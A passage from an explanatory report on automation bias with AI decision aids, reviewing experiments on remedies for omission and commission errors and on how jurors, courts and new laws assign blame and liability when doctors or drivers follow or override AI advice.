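Even the students who had learned about both errors followed 43% of the wrong directives. It is also unclear how much the lesson added to the plain instruction to check. Skitka reports a significant difference between those two groups, but her averages and standard deviations do not support it. With 32 individuals or pairs in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 0.72 errors she found more than one time in ten. It would produce the gap of 1.25 errors between the first and third groups much less often.

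A study of this size could easily have failed to detect an effect of training on omission errors, even one as large as the one-third reduction in commission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, so a one-third reduction would have been only about 0.6 events.

The result for pairs is more informative because the study was large enough to detect the improvement expected from two independent monitors. If each student independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time. The pairs evidently did not monitor independently. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, and each student may have relied on the other, as well as on the aid, to watch for events.

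The failure of the "Verify" prompt is easier to understand. The prompt appeared with every directive, so it did not help users tell which ones to doubt, and it never appeared when the aid missed an event.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing an aid's failures works better than only being warned about them. The researchers trained engineering students on the simulated life-support system described earlier and analysed the results of 23. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter's feedback ensured they knew about both misses.

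The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled most faults correctly but missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were small (the first row probably represents 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11), but the difference is large. Students who had seen the aid miss faults opened more readings per minute while no alarm was on (19.1, compared with 14.4), but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly. For the other students, the first real miss seems to have had the same effect as the training.

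Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned, but they did not look at more readings when there was no alarm. The benefit was again specific to the failure they had experienced, so a training course would need to include both wrong diagnoses and missed alarms.

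In the 2008 experiment, students who made one error were no more likely to make the other, and Bahner and colleagues conclude that the errors are independent. But with so few students and only three failures each, the experiment could have missed a moderate link. Both errors may still come from poor attention to other information, but monitoring a system when the aid has raised no alarm and checking the aid's diagnosis appear to be separate habits.

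### Warning people that the aid can be wrong

Three visual-search experiments at the University of Warwick tested how strong a warning needs to be. In each, about 40 people without medical training searched mammograms for masses that the researchers had added. Red boxes simulated the marks of detection software. The boxes marked 60% of the masses correctly, were in the wrong place for another 20%, and were absent for the remaining 20%.

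In the first experiment, half of the participants read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers. The other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. Which description they read made no significant difference to misses or false alarms.

The second experiment used a stronger message. One group read that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them, and the other read that they should use them. The warned group made fewer false alarms when a box marked healthy tissue and missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place. They still found about as many of the correctly marked cancers as the other group. But the warning made no detectable difference to how many cancers they found in images without a box.

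Half of the images in that experiment contained a cancer. When the researchers lowered the share to 10%, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer significantly reduced misses. Cancers are even rarer in real screening. The experiments also had no group with neutral instructions, so some of the difference may have come from encouraging one group to use the boxes.

In Vicente and Matute's experiment with an invented disease, the warning also reduced commission errors, mostly those that followed false alarms. The AI gave a verdict on every image, so people always had a verdict to doubt.

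### Showing what the AI's answer is based on

Some AI products display a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study of heatmaps by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammography examinations first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings.

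The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale for rating mammograms, without telling the radiologists. The radiologists saw some recommendations before making their own judgement and others afterwards.

| Wrong recommendations adopted | AI alone | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown before the radiologist's judgement | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| AI shown after the radiologist's judgement | 33.9% | 17.2% |
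| AI shown before, two least experienced radiologists | 41.7% | 20.0% |

The last row suggests a fall from 25 of 60 readings to 12. The two most experienced radiologists adopted 30.0% of the wrong recommendations with AI alone and about 17% with heatmaps.

The heatmap session always came last, so the radiologists may have improved because they had learned to distrust the AI or remembered some of the images. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.38 for the first row, but the researchers' statistical model gives 0.56, a smaller reduction.

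The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps more effective. They altered the recommendations, but the heatmaps came from the AI model. If they left the heatmaps unaltered, a radiologist could have seen a raised cancer rating beside a heatmap that highlighted nothing suspicious. When a model's own recommendation is wrong, its heatmap may be just as misleading.

An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues found much less benefit from explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians who received predictions from a systematically biased AI model had a diagnostic accuracy of 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them. The difference was not statistically significant. Both experiments concern commission errors, since the AI always gave an answer.

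### Judging before seeing the advice

People who have formed their own view may find it easier to notice when the aid's advice conflicts with the evidence. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this idea and two related ones online with 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right suggestion three times out of four.

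In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Three other designs were meant to make people think first. One required an initial answer before showing the suggestion, another showed it only on request, and the third imposed a 30-second wait.

| Choice of ingredient when the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary designs | Think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
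| Chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points with the ordinary designs and by 22, about half as much, with the think-first designs. The three think-first designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that giving an answer first works better than waiting.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57% with the think-first designs and 56% with the ordinary ones. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those questions. This rough estimate suggests that refusing good advice cancelled out most of the gain. With an aid that is wrong less than one time in four, there would be even fewer chances for the gains to outweigh the losses.

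Thinking first also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 mammograms would add more than eight hours. Participants rated the think-first designs as more complex, so people who have a choice may avoid them.

The Milan study gives little evidence that judging first protects experts. Radiologists adopted wrong recommendations almost as often when they made their own judgement first as when they saw the AI first. The two rates are not fully comparable, because the judge-first rate counts only cases in which a radiologist abandoned a correct judgement. It leaves out cases in which the radiologist's first judgement was already wrong, which if anything makes judging first look more protective than it was.

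People who judge a case before seeing an aid's advice can still use good advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, ten radiology residents read 112 examinations without AI and then reconsidered them with it. They changed 9.7% of their ratings, and the share they identified of the breasts that an expert panel judged suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. No group saw the AI's advice first, so the study cannot show whether the order mattered.

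Searching an image before seeing the aid's marks can reduce omission errors, because the first search covers the whole image. In an earlier experiment, untrained searchers missed fewer targets when the marks appeared after their first search than when the marks were there from the start. But breast-screening readers who used older detection software still missed more unmarked cancers than readers without it, even though they were also supposed to search first.

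### What can work when the aid is silent

| Remedy | Effect on omission errors | Effect on commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Working in pairs | None detected | None detected |
| "Verify" with each directive | None detected | None detected |
| Teaching people about both errors | None detected | About a third fewer |
| Seeing the aid miss faults in training | Large reduction at the first miss | None detected |
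| Seeing wrong diagnoses in training | No extra monitoring | More thorough checking |
| Strong warning | Fewer only with a mark elsewhere, when cancers were common | Fewer |
| Heatmaps and other explanations | Not tested | Halved in one study, little change in another |
| Judging first | Fewer in one experiment | Mixed results |

Prompts to verify, explanations and delays before advice all depend on the aid producing some output, so they cannot help when it misses a problem and stays silent. Applying them whenever the aid is silent would not solve this, because silence is usually correct and may last all day. A remedy for omissions has to follow a schedule that does not depend on the aid's output.

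One option is to have people check some cases without the aid. A hospital could hide the software's marks on a random sample of images until the radiologist had made a final decision. This would protect only the cases in the sample, but it would also show how many cancers radiologists find without the software, which is the baseline needed to measure excess error.

Planted test cases could maintain vigilance between real failures. A supervisor would add known problems that the aid does not flag, and tell people whether they had found them. The life-support experiment supports this indirectly, because experiencing a miss made students watch the system more closely. But it covered only a few hours and does not show how often people would need a reminder. Planted cases also take working time, and a hospital would have to make sure nobody treated them as real patients.

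A second reader can catch an omission only if the aid has not influenced that reader in the same way. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists double-read mammograms and discuss disagreements, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The readers were better overall at telling cancers from healthy cases, but some changed a correct suspicion to "healthy" because of a wrong AI result. These were commission errors, because the AI gave a result for every examination. But two readers who both rely on the absence of marks would have the same weakness.

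The 2004 mammography experiment suggests how much it could help to have a second reader work without the software. Readers with the software missed 79% of the cancers it had not marked, and readers without it missed 54%. If one reader's misses were unrelated to another's, two readers with the software would both miss 62% of these cancers, and a pair with only one using it would both miss 43%. In practice both figures would be higher, because readers tend to find the same cancers difficult.

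An independent reader for every case is expensive, and AI-supported screening in the MASAI trial detected more cancers than ordinary double reading even though only one radiologist read the cases with lower AI scores. A screening programme might therefore benefit more from having a second radiologist read a sample of the low-scoring cases without AI, because a cancer missed by both the AI and the first reader would otherwise go unnoticed in those cases.

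## Who is blamed or liable for following or overriding an AI recommendation?

A professional who uses an AI aid may be blamed or held liable for harm after following wrong advice, overriding correct advice, or missing a problem that the aid also missed. Researchers compare these cases with cases where the same harm occurred without AI. In several experiments, people judged overriding correct advice the most harshly, although it is neither an omission error nor a commission error.

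Blame is a moral judgement that anyone can make, whereas liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone for harm. In American courts, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent, so jurors' views about blame can affect liability. Several research groups have therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors.

### A radiologist who missed a brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with a simulated AI, also studied how jurors might judge radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which he and his colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people read about radiologists being sued, one for missing bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and another for missing an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied whether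 the story included an AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned its error rates.

In a follow-up by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), 282 people read the brain case. The AI flagged the scan in every version. Half read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and half read that the radiologist had examined it both before and after seeing the result.

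| What participants read about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| **Follow-up, in which the AI always found it** | |
| The radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
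| The radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version, but participants were much less forgiving when the AI had found it. They were not clearly more forgiving when the AI had also missed it. The gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, because each group had between 130 and 260 people, depending on whether everyone judged both cases.

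Judging a radiologist more harshly for dismissing a correct flag is partly reasonable, because the flag was a reason to look again. But the participants knew the flag was correct. When a disease is rare, most flags are false, so a radiologist who dismisses flags after a careful look will usually be right, but a jury sees only a case in which she was wrong.

Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as "magic" and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This explanation fits less well when the AI and the radiologist agreed, because a fallible AI's agreement should count for less. Participants who learned that the AI's all-clears were rarely wrong may have concluded that a bleed it missed must have been very hard to see.

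In the follow-up, a second reading reduced the share of participants who sided with the patient to about the level in the first experiment's version without AI. The radiologist who read twice had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. The second reading did not help the patient in the story, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. In experiments on real decisions, judging before seeing the advice had mixed effects on commission errors.

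### Doctors who accepted or rejected treatment advice

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer in a March 2020 experiment. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version, so the advice was wrong when the doctor accepted it and right when the doctor overrode it.

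Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability. The analysis covers the 1,356 people who passed the comprehension checks.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 248 German doctors and 1,358 other German adults. They included doctors because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

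| Average rating of the doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| **Average gain from following the AI** | **1.2** | **0.4** | **0.5** | **0.2** |
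| **Average gain from giving the standard dose** | **0.7** | **0.3** | **0.2** | **0.3** |

The last two rows follow from the averages above them. (The paper prints one of the German doctors' averages as 60.07, which must mean 6.07.)

In the 2020 sample, following the AI improved a doctor's rating almost twice as much as giving the standard dose did. Participants thought it more reasonable to give five times the standard dose on the AI's advice than to reject that advice and give the standard dose, though Tobia and colleagues call the difference small. They conclude that doctors can protect themselves by accepting advice to give standard care, but that rejecting advice to give non-standard care offers no similar protection.

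Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American result as a replication, and the four averages are in the same order as in 2020. But the gain from following the AI was about a third as large. Public attitudes may have changed, or the samples may have differed, since the researchers excluded about a third of the participants in the first study and almost half in the second. German adults gave the least weight to following the AI. German doctors were the most lenient group, and considered it equally reasonable to accept either kind of advice.

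All three researchers behind the original study took part in the later one, so it is not fully independent. Both studies used a single story about one drug, without the opposing expert witnesses that a real jury would hear. Neither included a doctor without AI, so they cannot show whether having the AI helped or hurt the doctor's legal position.

### Drivers who share control with a car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examined blame for fatal car crashes. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who could take over. Each driver could be a person or a machine. In a "missed intervention", the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian.

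When the car drives and a person supervises, as with Tesla's Autopilot, a missed intervention means failing to correct the car's mistake, and a bad intervention means overriding the car when it was right. In the first study, 786 people rated the blame and causal responsibility of both the person and the car from 0 to 100. The published statistical model implies ratings of about 85 for a person who wrongly took over and 19 for the car, compared with about 76 for a person who failed to take over. Omission bias would predict the difference between the two ratings of the person, but the car had also made a mistake in the missed intervention, so participants may have assigned it some of the blame.

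The car and its maker received an average of 57 points of blame when a human supervisor failed to intervene and 68 when the second driver was also a machine. The main driver made the same mistake in both cases, so the presence of a person who could have prevented the crash reduced the blame on the machine.

This effect varied greatly in size. When both drivers had made a mistake, participants in the first two studies rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. In the last study, which used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans and stories that looked like newspaper articles, the gap was only 2.6 points. The direction was the same in all five studies, but the small gap in the last study gives little reason to expect the public to be lenient with car makers.

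Courts have held both drivers and companies responsible for crashes involving automated driving. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal Autopilot crash to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, and 33% to Tesla. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

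### What a court asks in a negligence case

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused an injury as a result. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same speciality would have done, so a wrong decision is not necessarily negligent. Courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish the standard.

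Negligence depends on whether a competent professional would have avoided the mistake, not on whether the AI caused it. If a radiologist misses a cancer that the software left unmarked, the court asks whether a competent reader would have seen it. The missing mark is not a defence in itself. But if most careful readers would have missed the same cancer without the software, the radiologist was probably not negligent. The unaided error rate is therefore useful evidence in court as well as in research, although ordinary readers may perform worse than the law requires. Lawyers who file citations invented by an AI have a weaker defence, because any competent lawyer would have looked the cases up.

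Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises the most influential analysis of medical AI and negligence, which Price, Gerke and Cohen set out in 2019. Their eight scenarios vary by whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows its advice. Only four of the eight end in injury, and without an injury there is no malpractice claim.

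| How the injury happened | Liability under current US law | If following AI becomes accepted practice | Rating by US adults, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed wrong advice to give standard care | Unlikely | Unlikely | 5.77 |
| Doctor followed wrong advice to give non-standard care | Likely | Less likely | 5.09 |
| Doctor rejected right advice and gave standard care | Unlikely | More likely | 4.55 |
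| Doctor rejected right advice and gave non-standard care | Likely | Likely | 3.87 |

Under current law, liability depends on the treatment given, not on what the AI recommended. Price and colleagues therefore concluded that the legally safest way to use AI is "as a confirmatory tool". A doctor who wants to avoid liability would follow the AI's advice when it matches standard care and ignore it otherwise, even when the AI is right. Gerke gave the same advice in October 2025, according to Medical Economics.

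The participants' ratings don't match this analysis in the middle two rows. Participants considered following the AI's non-standard advice more reasonable than rejecting it, whereas rejecting it is safer under the legal analysis. A real jury would hear instructions and expert evidence about standard care, which might bring its verdict closer to the legal analysis.

The analysis also fits treatment better than diagnosis. A doctor can know the standard dose before treating a patient, but a radiologist has no standard answer to whether a particular scan shows bleeding. The standard of care is to read the scan carefully, and a patient's lawyer can present the AI's flag as evidence that a careful reader would have seen the bleed. So a radiologist who overrides a flag can't rely on standard care for protection as easily as a doctor who prescribes the usual dose.

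### How the standard of care could change

As more doctors use AI, courts may come to regard its use as part of competent practice. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent if they fail to use an accurate AI tool that would have prevented an error. In focus groups described by Medical Economics, 18 American and European surgeons did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, but many expected that to change.

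The change would probably protect doctors who follow AI from liability before it exposed those who don't. Many American courts accept a practice if a respectable minority of the profession supports it. Following an AI's non-standard advice could therefore become defensible while most doctors still do something else, and rejecting it could remain defensible long after most doctors had begun to follow it.

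Even if the law required doctors to use AI, it would not require them to follow every recommendation. For example, a competent doctor would not treat a pregnant patient's mild nausea with a drug known to cause birth defects just because software recommended it. Courts would still have to decide how thoroughly a reasonable doctor checks a recommendation, which is difficult when nobody can inspect the reasons for it. The amount of checking expected will probably differ between fields, because it is easier to check a spot that an AI marks on an image than its prediction of a patient's suicide risk.

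### The hospital and the maker

A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence, and sometimes for the negligence of independent doctors whom patients reasonably believe to be acting on its behalf. It might also be liable for its own negligence, for instance if it buys an unsuitable AI system or doesn't check how well the system works. American courts have long applied similar duties to hiring doctors, but it is unclear how far they would extend those duties to software.

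Sánchez describes a case that shows why the hospital's role matters. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A hospital can discover such rates from its thousands of records, which a doctor who sees alerts for one patient at a time can hardly do.

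A patient can sue the AI's maker for negligence or for a defective product. Product liability generally doesn't require proof that the maker was careless, but it does require a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings. American courts have often been reluctant to apply it to medical software, partly because the doctor makes the final decision. So having a person who can override the AI may protect its maker in court. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, a human supervisor similarly reduced the blame placed on the machine.

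That reluctance may be weakening. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot. The ruling concerned a consumer app and did not decide how courts should treat software that advises professionals. Makers of medical devices can have another defence, because the US Supreme Court held in 2008 that the most demanding form of federal approval blocks many claims under state law. But most AI devices have reached the market by an easier route that doesn't offer this protection.

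Contracts can also determine who pays. Digital Diagnostics, which makes a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation, has accepted liability for injuries caused by its system. Makers whose software only advises a doctor have less reason to offer to accept liability.

### Recent changes in the law

As of late 2026, no American court appears to have resolved whether a doctor is negligent for following or overriding an AI's advice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) points out that most malpractice cases settle privately and that the rest can take years. The legal predictions above therefore apply general rules to a situation courts have hardly examined.

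Since January 2026, a California law has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still deny negligence or argue that someone else shares the fault. A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets doctors use AI in diagnosis but requires them to review the records it produces and tell patients they use it. Neither law specifies when a doctor should reject an AI's advice.

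Doctors' organisations want to limit their members' share of the liability. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors who use AI products as intended. The association also wants hospitals, insurers and software companies to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has argued that its members should not automatically be liable for tools that others develop or supply, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

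British claims and complaints involving AI are only beginning to appear. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. Patient Safety Learning reports that the doctors' regulator received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The regulator closed six of the 2025 complaints without an investigation.

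The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue makers. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. But courts can order makers to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

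The directive also bars makers from paying an injured person less because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. A doctor's failure to notice a defective AI's mistake would therefore not reduce the patient's claim against the maker, although the maker might be able to recover some of the money from the doctor. In the Tesla verdict, by contrast, the company owed only its 33% share of the ordinary compensation.

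The directive does not cover a doctor's own negligence, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal changes little for decision aids because, according to the proposal's explanatory text, there was no need to cover cases in which an AI only gave advice and a person then made the harmful decision.

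### Does liability push professionals to agree with AI?

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, argues that radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI because a lawyer can use the disagreement against them if they turn out to be wrong. According to Penn State, he adds that patients then bear the burden of unnecessary tests. The mock jurors' harsh response to an overridden flag supports his view, but the jury experiments did not test whether this incentive affects doctors' decisions.

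In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, doctors worried about their legal position if an AI disagreed with their own assessment, for example by flagging a patient as a suicide risk. Some radiologists in the aneurysm study had the same worry.

The closest evidence on actual decisions comes from Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists recommended slightly fewer needless scans when they believed the AI's result would not stay in the patient's file. Fear of a permanent record might explain only about a sixth of the increase in needless scans after false alarms. This estimate is rough because the experiment had few radiologists and only eight wrongly flagged patients. The radiologists may also have been concerned about their reputation as well as lawsuits.

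The belief about the record had no significant effect on missed cancers. This makes sense because the legal risks are unequal. A radiologist who dismisses a correct flag may face a lawsuit over a death, whereas one who follows a mistaken flag usually causes an unnecessary scan, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. An AI's "normal" verdict creates no similar pressure to agree, because a radiologist who overrides it and orders a scan runs little legal risk, and one who accepts it has no clear protection if the patient turns out to be ill. Liability is therefore likely to encourage doctors to follow flags more than "normal" verdicts, which would increase commission errors after mistaken flags but might prevent some missed diagnoses.

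For treatment, the pressure could go the other way. If Price and colleagues are right about current law, a doctor who fears a lawsuit should reject an AI's non-standard advice, whatever its quality. Tacconelli and colleagues, however, conclude from their ratings that doctors have a strong incentive to accept standard advice but considerable freedom when the advice is non-standard. Both analyses imply that doctors should accept an AI's recommendation of standard care. They differ only on non-standard advice, which is where AI could improve on standard care.

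Even if a doctor is more likely to lose each lawsuit when AI is used, AI doesn't necessarily make the doctor's work legally riskier, because overall risk also depends on how often patients come to harm. Suppose a radiologist would lose 56% of lawsuits over missed bleeds without AI and 75% of those in which an AI had found the bleed. If the same share of misses led to lawsuits, the radiologist would lose no more cases overall as long as the AI prevented at least about a quarter of the misses. This calculation leaves out that a recorded flag might make patients or their lawyers more willing to sue.

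Sánchez calls the claim that AI increases defensive testing an untested hypothesis. Researchers could test it directly by randomly assigning doctors to be told that a court would or would not see the AI's output, then comparing how often each group followed its correct and incorrect advice. Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving reasons other than the fact that the AI made it. A jury could then judge the doctor's reasons as well as the outcome, but no experiment has yet shown whether such a note would reduce the penalty for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right.
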